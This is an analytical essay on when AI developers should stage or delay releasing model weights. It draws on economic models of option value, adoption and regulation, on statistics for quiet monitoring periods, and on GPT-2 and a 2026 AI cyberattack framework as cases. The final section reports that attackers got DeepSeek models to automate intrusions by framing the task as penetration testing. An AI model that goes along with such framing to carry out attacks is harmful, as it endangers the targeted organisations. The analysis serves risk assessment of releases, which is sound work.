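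A developer can no longer withhold a model once its weights leak, and a rival's release can make withholding pointless. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the developer is still willing to withhold the model. By the end of a stage, it may be reluctant to do so because it has promised the model to customers and its staff have spent months preparing for release.

In the example, waiting is worth 61.4 to a developer that is certain to withhold the model after an alarm, and 38.6 to one that is certain to release it anyway. Releasing now is worth 50, almost exactly halfway between the two. The stage is therefore worth its delay only if the developer is at least 50% likely to act on an alarm. A critic who believes that a company will release its model regardless should prefer no stage, unless the time is useful for preparation.

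OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 gives mixed evidence on whether a developer would really stop a staged release. The company named findings that could stop the last stage, but it also wanted to complete the sequence as an example for others. A developer can make stopping a more credible option by announcing in advance which findings would stop a release and letting someone with less to gain from the release decide whether those findings have been made.

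### When delay is irreversible too

A developer that waits can still release the weights later, but some of what is lost in the meantime may be gone for good. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes a similar tension in climate policy. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, because it may be unable to undo the damage. But it may also want to spend less on pollution controls, because it cannot recover the money if they turn out to be unnecessary.

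*Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) models two opposing effects. Irreversible warming adds option value to early action if there is some chance that being unable to reverse it will matter, while irreversible investment in cutting emissions favours waiting. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, also considers policies with sunk costs alongside permanent damage. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economic effect of irreversible investment is often larger. The argument for delaying a release because it is permanent therefore also depends on what else is permanent.

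Irreversibility is a separate consideration only when it removes a choice that the developer may later want. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A hospital that can't use a model in March, for example, permanently loses that month of use. But this is an ordinary loss from delay, and the running example already includes such losses in its 2 per month.

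Delay can do this if the opportunity to release is temporary. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay sometimes means missing an important window. For example, programmers may build their tools around another family of models during the stage and never switch back. Suppose this might happen within six months and would make a later release worthless. Waiting is then worth 61.4 multiplied by the chance that it doesn't happen, so the developer should release now if the chance that it does is more than about 19%.

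### When to stop

A developer that has finished one stage can always run another, and the argument for waiting seems to apply again. Maler and Fisher (2006) discuss this kind of choice as an "optimal stopping problem" in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*. One of their examples is when, if ever, to cut down an old forest that is also valuable while it stands.

The usual method is backward induction. The decision-maker works out the best choice at the last decision, uses its value to find the best choice at the one before, and continues back to the present. Suppose the developer can run at most two six-month stages, which work independently of each other and have the same detection and false-alarm rates as before. By month 12, a safe release is worth only 76.

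| Decision | Probability of danger | Value of release | Value of another stage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12, no alarm in either stage | 0.9% | 67.0 | – | Release |
| Month 12, alarm in second stage only | 21.0% | −129 | – | Withhold |
| Month 6, no alarm | 2.2% | 66.6 | 62.8 | Release |
| Month 6, alarm | 38.7% | −294 | 0 | Withhold |
| Start | 5.0% | 50.0 | 61.4 | Run first stage |

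After a quiet first stage, the second has a 93.8% chance of being quiet too, which would lead to a release worth 67.0. The second stage is therefore worth 0.938 × 67.0 = 62.8. Releasing at month 6 is worth 66.6, so the developer should release then and skip the second stage.

The second stage is as good at detecting danger as the first, but its information is worth only 7.4, compared with 22.25 for the first. The quiet result has already moved the probability well below the threshold, so there is less harm left to prevent. The loss from each month of waiting has hardly changed, at about 1.86, so the second stage is worthwhile only if it takes less than 7.4 / 1.86, or about four months.

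Bernanke uses an urn of black and white marbles to illustrate how later evidence loses influence. The share of white marbles represents an investor's estimate of the probability that conditions are good, and each new observation adds one marble. An extra marble can change the share a lot when the urn holds only a few, but barely changes it when the urn holds many.

The four-month limit holds only if the two stages are independent. If the second stage repeats the first stage's tests, it will probably miss many of the same dangers. A second stage that detected only 30% of the dangerous models missed by the first would have to finish in under a month to be worth the delay. One that used a different method and detected 90% of them could run for up to about seven months. A developer that wants a second stage should therefore use it to look for problems that the first could not have found.

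Abraham Wald, a statistician, solved a similar problem during the Second World War. Under his rule, an inspector tests a batch of goods one item at a time and multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far. The inspector rejects the batch if the product rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item. If α is the acceptable rate of rejecting good batches and β the acceptable rate of accepting bad ones (a different β from the one in the investment formula), the upper limit is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower limit is approximately β/(1 − α). Among tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest items on average.

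The developer's rule has the same form, with limits on the probability of danger. At month 6, one more stage is worthwhile only if that probability is between about 2.8% and 16.7%. The first stage leaves it at either 2.2% or 38.7%, so either result ends the process. The range was slightly wider at the start, from 2.9% to 18.8%. It narrows because a safe release loses value every month. Like Wald's inspector, the developer has no fixed number of stages to complete. If it committed in advance to several six-month stages, it would keep waiting after a quiet result that should have led to release.

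If more than two stages are possible, an alarm need not end testing. Withholding the model has a value of zero in the example, so the developer loses nothing by testing further. If every stage were independent, four stages in a row without an alarm would reduce the probability of danger from 38.7% to about 1.9%, and the developer should then release the model at month 30. Allowing for this later release raises the plan's value only from 61.4 to about 62.3, because few models would get that far and a safe release would by then be worth only 40.

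### A real-options model of AI releases

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies this theory to the timing of AI products. Its model is meant to explain why companies go quiet for long periods, publish several minor updates and occasionally replace the underlying system. A company privately observes its technical state and reputation, which drift at random. It can make a cheap, easily reversed "patch" or a more expensive "pivot" that is harder to undo. Each becomes worthwhile when the company's state reaches a particular level, as with Pindyck's investment threshold.

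The company also controls how often it publishes information about performance and safety. In Buhai's model, it can gain by announcing a short period of silence just before a major change, so that new signals don't disturb public beliefs. Buhai predicts that companies' published results will become less frequent and less varied shortly before a major release, then jump at the release. Researchers could test this with release notes and evaluation reports.

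The model is less useful for deciding whether to publish weights. Its basic payoffs cover the company and a buyer who chooses whether to adopt the product, but not harm to third parties. Its pivots are expensive to reverse, whereas nobody can reverse a weight release. Its silent periods also serve a different purpose from a stage, because the company already observes its own state and uses silence to control what others learn. So an outsider who sees a developer go quiet before a release can't assume that it is using the time to find out whether the AI model is safe.

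## Whether evidence comes from waiting or from releasing

In the running example, a six-month stage raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models. The evidence for an alarm can build up over time as researchers keep testing the model and improve their methods, which economists call learning by waiting. Other dangers appear only through learning by doing, when people use the model, because these dangers depend on what people choose to do with it.

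The distinction between evidence from waiting and evidence from releasing explains much of the disagreement about delay. If the evidence comes only from use, a developer that withholds its model's weights for six months will learn nothing and will be 11.4 worse off than if it had released them immediately. Tewari makes a similar point about companies adopting AI: they can watch the technology improve while they wait, but they learn how to use it only by running a pilot. With GPT-2, OpenAI drew on both private tests of the full model and public use of the smaller versions.

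### When time alone brings evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

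Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it has the same chance of arriving at any moment, however many sectors have switched. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence of safety. After t quiet years:

Odds of a disaster = prior odds × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a coming disaster arrives if it has not arrived yet. Acemoglu and Lensman use an example with a 20% prior probability that a disaster is coming and a λ of 0.05, so a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the probability to 8.4%, and forty reduce it to 3.3%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output.

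The best policy under these assumptions is gradual adoption, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good. With a growth advantage of 1.8 points, adoption should begin after about 9 years but take almost 60 to complete. Faster growth slows the later part of adoption because it raises the damage a disaster would do, while a short delay loses only a small part of the very large long-run gains. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

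In this model, nobody learns from the sectors that switch first, so society would become more confident at the same rate if no sector switched. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also say that early adoption might help people learn, and leave studying experiments in a few sectors to future work.

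Their result gives little support to a short stage. Six quiet months would lower the probability of a disaster only from 20% to 19.6%, a likelihood ratio of 0.975, compared with 0.42 for a quiet result in the running example. A developer that plans to wait months, not decades, needs a way to get evidence faster.

### When evidence comes only from use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In each of the model's two periods, a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. The prior probability that the AI is harmful is μ, and the planner gives the second period a weight of δ.

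If the AI is harmful, the planner's chance of finding out during the first period equals x₁, the level of adoption in that period. There are no false alarms. After a quiet first period, the posterior is:

μ̃ = μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ]

With no adoption, the posterior equals the prior and the planner gains nothing by waiting a period, whereas a quiet period with full adoption proves that the AI is safe.

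Suppose the planner can reverse adoption. It can then adopt fully, watch for damage and stop if any appears. The first period is worth b − μd on average. The second is worth b if the AI is safe and nothing if it is harmful, because the planner will have stopped. The total is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). For b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 32.2%. A planner who could not learn would adopt only if μ were below b/d, or 20%. Between 20% and 32.2%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether to continue. At a prior of 25%, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.25 in the first period and gain 0.675 in the second.

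Partial adoption in the first period can be worse than either full adoption or none. At the same 25% prior, any first-period adoption below 25% would leave the posterior above 20% even if nothing went wrong, so the planner would bear the expected damage and then stop anyway. As with the one-month stage in the running example, a little evidence may not be enough to change the decision.

### When adoption is permanent

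Now suppose the planner can expand adoption in the second period but not reduce it. If it intends to adopt fully after a quiet first period, the expected value is:

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The first part is what the planner would get by adopting x₁ now and moving to full adoption later, whatever happens in the meantime. The second part is the gain from discovering harm in time to protect those who have not yet adopted. This gain is zero if nobody adopts now, because the planner discovers nothing, and also if everybody does, because nobody is left to protect.

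The best level between the extremes is:

x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

With the same numbers and a prior of 15%, this gives 0.73. The planner should go almost three quarters of the way to full adoption and hold back the rest until it sees what happens.

Gans's draft of January 2024 gives different results in three places:

| | Correct result | With b = 1, d = 5, δ = 0.9 | Draft | With the same numbers |
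|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible: adopt fully if μ is below | (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) | 32.2% | (1 + δ)b / (d − δb) | 46.3% |
| Permanent: adopt fully if μ is below | b / [(1 + δ)d − δb] | 11.6% | Same | 11.6% |
| Permanent: best partial level at μ = 15% | 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)] | 0.73 | [b − μd + b(1 − δμ)] / [2δμ(d − b)] | 1.03 |
| Permanent: adopt partially if μ is below | Level at which the best plan is worth 0 | 23.1% | (1 + 2δ)b / [(1 + δ)d + δb] | 26.9% |

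The draft's formula for the reversible threshold has the wrong sign in its denominator. A planner with a prior of 40% who relied on it would adopt fully and lose 0.46 on average. The draft's formula for partial adoption gives a level above 1, which is impossible, at a prior where, under the draft's own rule, adoption should be partial. Both of the draft's limits for permanent adoption follow from the correct formula, so this is probably a transcription error in the algebra.

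The last error is in the reasoning. Gans checks that the planner would want to expand after a quiet first period, but not that the whole plan is better than adopting nothing, which is worth 0. At a prior of 25%, the best partial adoption is worth about −0.11.

Gans's main conclusions still hold in direction. If adoption is permanent, the possibility of learning from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can persuade a pessimistic one to try some adoption. In the example, though, it persuades only pessimistic planners with priors between 20% and 23.1%. The best first-period adoption level is about 41% at the top of that range and drops to zero just above it. In the journal version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

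### What tests can find without use

Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning", and his model can compare it with learning from use. In the next table, the prior is 15% and the other numbers are the same as before. The private tests detect 73% of harmful systems, which is also the proportion that the best level of permanent adoption would reveal.

| First period | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No adoption and no tests | 0.23 |
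| Full permanent adoption | 0.48 |
| 73% permanent adoption | 0.51 |
| No adoption, with private tests | 0.62 |
| Full reversible adoption | 1.02 |

Waiting is therefore the second-best option in the table if anyone can learn during the wait, and the worst if no one can. It is better than the best level of permanent adoption only if private tests detect at least 54% of harmful systems.

Gans expects private tests to work best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in ordinary use, as many drugs and building materials do. The tests are less reliable when the effects depend on how people adapt. For example, generative AI may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later help them by tutoring them individually. A short trial could find the early harm and miss the later benefit.

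In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, replies that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". If people can't learn during the pause, only those who are very worried have a reason to support it. This reply overlooks preparation as a reason to pause, since the letter also asked the laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety protocols.

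How much a developer can learn before releasing model weights depends on the danger. A developer can test privately whether its model can write working attack code, including after fine-tuning, but it is much harder to find out before release how many criminals would use the model, or whether they would switch to it from their existing tools.

### Testing on a limited group first

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm is proportional to adoption, so giving a harmful system to 1% of people reveals the harm only 1% of the time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users reveal more than later ones. In their model, a test on n people produces information with probability:

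(n / κ)^α

Here κ is the smallest group that is certain to produce information, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a test on a hundredth of that group has a 10% chance of producing information. If α is 0.1, the same test has a 63% chance. A low α therefore lets a developer learn a lot while exposing few people. The model does not specify α for any particular danger, so a developer would have to judge how low it is.

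Guerreiro and colleagues find that developers tend to test on too many people or skip the test, because they bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on the harm does not fully correct this. A developer that is certain its system is harmless expects never to pay the tax, and a regulator cannot adjust the tax for the developer's optimism without knowing what the developer believes.

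A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, because an optimistic developer will expand to the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first either approves full release or requires a test on a limited group. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system more widely or must withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of limited testing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, before any wider deployment.

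Their main result assumes that a developer can withdraw a system after the first period. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, and conclude that the regulator should then approve or forbid release immediately, without a test. That conclusion is too strong for staged release, because giving the second period no weight also removes the later decision about everyone who does not yet have the system. In Gans's model, that decision is what makes partial adoption worthwhile. A hosted test avoids this problem because the developer can end the test, even though it could not reverse a release that followed.

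### A limit that rises with the evidence

Real stages usually involve learning from both waiting and releasing, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. It describes a technology by its level, meaning how far a firm has developed or deployed it, and by the time that has passed. Evidence can arrive when the level rises, when time passes, or only after both. For example, a side effect might show up only in people who have used a technology for years, so neither a brief mass release nor a long private study would find it.

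The level can never go down, so raising it risks a permanent mistake, while waiting postpones the benefits. The firm chooses how fast to raise it, but it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. A regulator can respond with taxes, limits or both.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's level at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, using only its own information. The firm can go up to the cap without penalty but no further. As evidence arrives, the regulator decides how much to raise the cap.

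Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the firm might privately learn and however much more willing than society it is to take risks. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than the regulator choosing the level directly, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. If the firm knows more and stays below the cap, it must have seen a reason for caution. Since the firm is keener on risk than society, society should also want it to slow down whenever it chooses to. The outcome is then at least as good as under direct control.

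The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. For instance, a regulator that also taxed growth below the cap might find that the tax was making the firm stop too early, and would then do better to drop it.

These results depend on the technology being either good or bad, with nothing in between. There must also be only one firm, which knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks in a particular mathematical sense, and the regulator must be able to enforce the cap. The theorems concern the worst case, so a regulator that knew how the firm learned might do better on average with another policy. They also don't determine the level of the cap, which Koh and Sanguanmoo regard as a question for democratic debate.

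Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), adds that the limit should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change. For a staged release, this means widening access only in response to evidence that an outsider can examine. Greater confidence among the developer's staff is not enough, since it may just be the optimism that the limit is meant to guard against.

### Getting use without commitment

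These models fit public weights badly in one respect, because a developer that publishes weights can't limit who adopts them, even if downloads start slowly. Gans's planner, by contrast, can stop adoption at 73% and still protect the remaining 27%.

Hosted access is closer to Gans's reversible case. In the example with a 15% prior, full reversible adoption is worth about twice as much as the best level of permanent adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

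In the running example, if the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, a six-month stage must detect at least 35% of dangerous models to be worth the delay. Suppose a certain number of hosted users would raise detection to the original 60%. If detection is proportional to the number of users, the stage needs at least 58% of that number to break even. If detection rises with the square root of the number of users, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model with an α of 0.5, a third is enough. With fewer users than the break-even number, the developer should either admit more or skip the stage.

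The kind of use matters as well as the amount. A few skilled testers with permission to fine-tune the full model may reveal more about misuse than thousands of people drafting emails. Giving them the weights would make the test more realistic but increase the chance of a leak, so the developer may prefer to let them fine-tune the model on its own servers.

Another problem with testing a weaker version first is that the lessons may not carry over to a stronger one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when a developer that keeps building more capable models should pause to learn about safety. An early pause protects every later step. Postponing the pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early lessons would have gone out of date, and even then the loss of early protection may be too great. The same reasoning can help a developer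 choose what to offer in a stage. If lessons from a small model will still hold for the full one, the developer can offer the small model first and start learning early at little risk. If not, it needs to offer the full model through hosted access.

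## What a quiet interval between stages shows

Seeing no misuse during a stage is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have caused some misuse by the end of the stage and someone would probably have noticed it. Statisticians call the chance that a test finds a real problem its "power". The six-month stage in the running example has an invented power of 60%. To estimate a real figure, a developer has to consider how often people would misuse a dangerous model, how much of that misuse anyone would detect, and how long the stage lasts.

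### The rule of three

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never yet gone badly wrong. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation n times without a death, and the risk of death is p each time. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the risk, the less likely the record, so we can look for the risk at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

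The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommend it to surgeons with more than 30 cases. After 100 operations without a death, for example, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

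Misuse can happen at any moment, so a developer needs a version of the rule that covers events over time. If detected incidents occur independently at an average rate of r a month, the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−rt). This equals 5% when r is about 3/t. Six months without a detected incident therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, an average rate above about one detected incident every two months.

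The true number of incidents may be much higher. If λ is the monthly rate of all incidents and d is the share that someone detects, the upper limit is:

λ = 3 / (d × t)

If d is 20% and the stage lasts six months, the limit is 3 / 1.2, or 2.5 incidents a month. A record of no detections would not be unusual enough to rule out 15 incidents during the stage.

This limit is the rate at which a quiet stage would happen only 5% of the time. That differs from a rate that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, which also depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits out of caution may lead to worse decisions. It recommends choosing a prior that reflects all the available information and using the whole posterior in the calculation. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism of the rule of three also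 compounds when people combine several probabilities. A developer that multiplied an upper limit on the number of incidents by an upper limit on the damage from each would get a figure much more pessimistic than "95%" suggests.

### How long a dangerous model can stay quiet

To compare a quiet stage with the decision threshold, the developer needs the chance that a dangerous model would produce one:

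Probability of quiet if dangerous = e^(−λdt)

Suppose a dangerous model would lead to one incident every two months on average (λ = 0.5 per month), and the developer would detect 20% of incidents. Suppose also that a safe model leads to no incidents and that there are no false alarms. The chance that the developer detects no incidents from a dangerous model over six months is e^(−0.6), or 55%, so the stage has a power of only 45%.

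A developer with a 20% prior would lower its probability of danger to about 12% after six quiet months. This is still above the 10% threshold, so the developer should keep withholding the weights. The probability would reach 10% after about eight quiet months. But the threshold also falls over time, because a safe release loses value, so release becomes better than withholding only after about ten and a half months.

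Even then, the developer may do better by watching for longer. If the model is dangerous, each extra month has about a 10% chance of exposing it and avoiding a loss of 900, so the month is worth about 90. If the model is safe, the extra month loses 2. Watching is therefore worthwhile until the probability of danger falls to 2/92, or about 2.2%. A developer that started at 20% would reach that level after about 24 quiet months, and one that started at 5% after just under nine.

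None of these periods matches the 30 months needed to rule out a rate of 0.5 at 95% confidence. That confidence level is a research convention and doesn't reflect how harmful a dangerous release would be or how much users lose by waiting.

A developer with a 5% prior would release the model after a quiet stage or with no stage. The stage is still worth 8.9 to this developer, after subtracting the loss from delay, because it might reveal misuse.

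The next table varies the two rates. The last two columns are for a 20% prior and leave out the loss from delay.

| Situation | Incidents a month (λ) | Share detected (d) | Power over six months | Probability of danger after six quiet months | Quiet months needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 12.1% | 8.1 |
| Better monitoring | 0.5 | 80% | 91% | 2.2% | 2.0 |
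| Frequent misuse | 5 | 20% | 99.8% | Under 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Secretive users | 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 17.7% | 32 |
| Rare disaster that everyone would notice | 0.02 | 100% | 11% | 18.1% | 41 |

Only the product of λ, d and t matters, so doubling the share of incidents detected has the same effect as doubling the length of the stage. A developer that wants an answer soon will usually prefer better monitoring to a longer stage.

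If unrelated events raise false alarms equally often for safe and dangerous models, quiet stages become rarer, but the likelihood ratio of a quiet stage is still e^(−λdt). The false alarms do make any given alarm weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

### What lowers the power

The last row of the table is the most troubling, because a loss as large as 900 might well come from a single disaster. If a dangerous model would cause one such disaster about every four years, six months without one is only weak evidence that the model is safe. A quiet interval therefore provides the least information about the harms that most affect the threshold.

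Delays in misuse and in reporting also shorten the useful part of a stage. Suppose people need three months to build tools around a model, and victims and investigators need another two to discover and report the misuse. A six-month stage would then leave only one month for detecting misuse. In the worked case, the power would fall from 45% to about 10%, and a quiet stage would lower a 20% prior only to 18.4%. Each month of delay adds a month to the quiet period the developer needs.

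The formula also assumes a steady rate of incidents, but the rate may be close to zero until somebody publishes an easy-to-use program and then rise suddenly. A quiet period before then is therefore weak evidence about how many incidents will follow.

Some attackers may also hold back until the full model is out. When OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 could change its plan for the last stage, it also told any patient attacker what to avoid in the meantime. This is probably a minor problem with ordinary criminals, because each of them gains from using the model now and restraint would be pointless if others misused it anyway. A state agency that wants the stronger version has more reason to wait.

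Once weights are public, the developer can see very little of how the model is used. It loses the usage records that hosted access provides and has to rely on whatever turns up elsewhere, such as forum posts, published code, reports from victims and investigations by security companies. If these reveal an incident, somebody then has to trace it to that particular model.

For all these reasons, a developer is unlikely to know what share of misuse it would detect, and this uncertainty can make a quiet interval less informative than a low but known share would. Suppose the developer thinks d is equally likely to be 40% or zero, perhaps because the people most likely to misuse the model never discuss their work. The average of d is still 20%, but six quiet months now reduce the probability of danger only from 20% to 14%. Because the developer cannot rule out that the model is dangerous and that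 its monitoring would detect none of the misuse, the probability never falls below 11.1%, however long the quiet lasts, so waiting alone cannot bring it below the developer's threshold of 10%.

### What OpenAI monitored during the GPT-2 stages

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 is the best-documented attempt to learn from a quiet interval. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. OpenAI also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence, and tested some forms of misuse itself. It divided the people who might misuse the model into three groups: those with few skills and resources, those able to build a product such as a spam tool, and "advanced persistent threats" (skilled,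 well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers).

OpenAI found people discussing misuse on the public forums but found no direct misuse. It attributed the discussion, which had declined by the middle of May, to press coverage of the February announcement. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI also found a few explicit public plans for misuse, but saw no sign in follow-up monitoring that the people behind them could carry them out. Others had built programs that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, and these programs could serve good or bad purposes. By November some people were discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code or documentation to do it.

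Summaries of the monitoring sometimes left out the public plans and the fact that the search mostly covered places where amateurs talk. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had not found any attempts at malicious use, and the news summary *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that it had found no malicious uses. Both fairly describe what people had done with the model, but they omit these two details.

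Solaiman and colleagues interpret the quiet more cautiously. They write that state-sponsored groups are notoriously hard to monitor, that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They add that building tools like the chat programs into a working operation takes a long time. Their main conclusion covers only less skilled users, whose threat was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

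The power calculation supports a conclusion of about that size. The full model came out roughly two and a half months after the 774-million version. Suppose that forum users would have misused that version twice a month if it had been dangerous in their hands, and that OpenAI would have noticed half of the cases. OpenAI would then have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one case before the full release. With the rates from the worked case, the chance would have been only 22%. For a government that kept its work private, the chance was close to zero, so seeing no misuse was not evidence either way. These rates are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own estimates, so nobody can calculate the actual power of its monitoring.

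Better detection of machine-written text might have helped people notice more of the misuse, but research at the time was discouraging. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University picked the most readable of each batch of news stories written by GPT-2 and showed them to people. People found the stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. Readers who can't tell that a program wrote a text have no reason to report it.

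OpenAI trained a program that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but warned that this was too low to rely on by itself. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, and the program misclassifies 5% of GPT-2 posts and 5% of other posts. It would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would come from GPT-2. OpenAI released the program only with the full model, too late to help outsiders look for misuse between the stages.

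Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, found a more promising approach. They tested GROVER, a program that can write and detect fake news, on text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. It flagged only a small percentage of that text as fake, but it almost never flagged human writing. The researchers concluded that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason for suspicion. By the rule of three, with a 1% detection rate, a network would have to publish about 300 posts before the chance of at least one flag reached 95%. This could expose a large campaign, but only if somebody had already thought to check those accounts.

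The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each. This was direct evidence of what the model could do, whether or not any extremist had tried it. OpenAI released the full model anyway, apparently because it gave more weight to the absence of people ready to use the capability. That was also the part of its evidence most likely to change over time. Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to build a simple interface for producing text in bulk, which would let unskilled people misuse such models, but they thought the timing was hard to predict.

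### How long recent misuse took to surface

A program of roughly this kind appeared in 2026, though for computer intrusions instead of text. Artex is an open-source framework that directs a language model through the steps of a cyberattack, from finding targets to copying their data. It is meant for penetration testing, in which security staff, with permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. It can use almost any model, including hosted ones such as Claude and GPT.

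Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates Artex's release to August, while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates it to July and reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks. According to the FBI alert, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, malicious use had begun by August.

Little was reported publicly for some time after that. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies had been fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 8 October, the developer of Artex acknowledged that criminals had abused it. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, about three months after the earliest abuse it describes. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in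 AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

A developer that ended a stage in late September could therefore have truthfully reported no visible rise in attacks, although the NCSC later said one was starting then. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to the FBI. Discovering and reporting the attacks took months. In the worked case, a three-month delay of this kind would reduce the power of a six-month stage from 45% to 26%.

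Investigators can be much quicker when attackers are careless. The security company CrowdStrike first saw activity from one Artex controller on 17 October and published its findings on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that the controller intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, files and records of what the agents had done. These showed CrowdStrike that the group was using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and had targeted more than 200 organisations. Without such a mistake, a victim might learn that someone had broken in but not which model the attackers had used.

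Counts of Artex installations are also biased towards those that are easy to see. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that the security company Censys had found 1,465 computers with Artex control panels open to the internet. The FBI cited a later figure of more than 1,600 and said the real total was probably much higher, because many installations sit behind firewalls. According to ThreatRoundup, a broader count found 8,427 exposed panels between 1 June and 24 November, and about 90% of them first appeared after the developer had removed Artex from the code-sharing site GitHub. Some belong to legitimate researchers, so none of these figures is a count of attackers.

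These cases probably understate the usual delay, because they include only misuse that has already been discovered. An operation that started in August and remains hidden is not among them, and its delay is longer than any of those above.

It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks to the new frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' installations, because they are capable and cheap and show no obvious safeguards when the user describes the task as penetration testing. But DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so this does not show how many attackers downloaded the weights. Amazon found groups stealing access keys to AI models and using them to pay for further attacks. The NCSC also said the tools exploit familiar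 weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, though they work faster and at greater scale.

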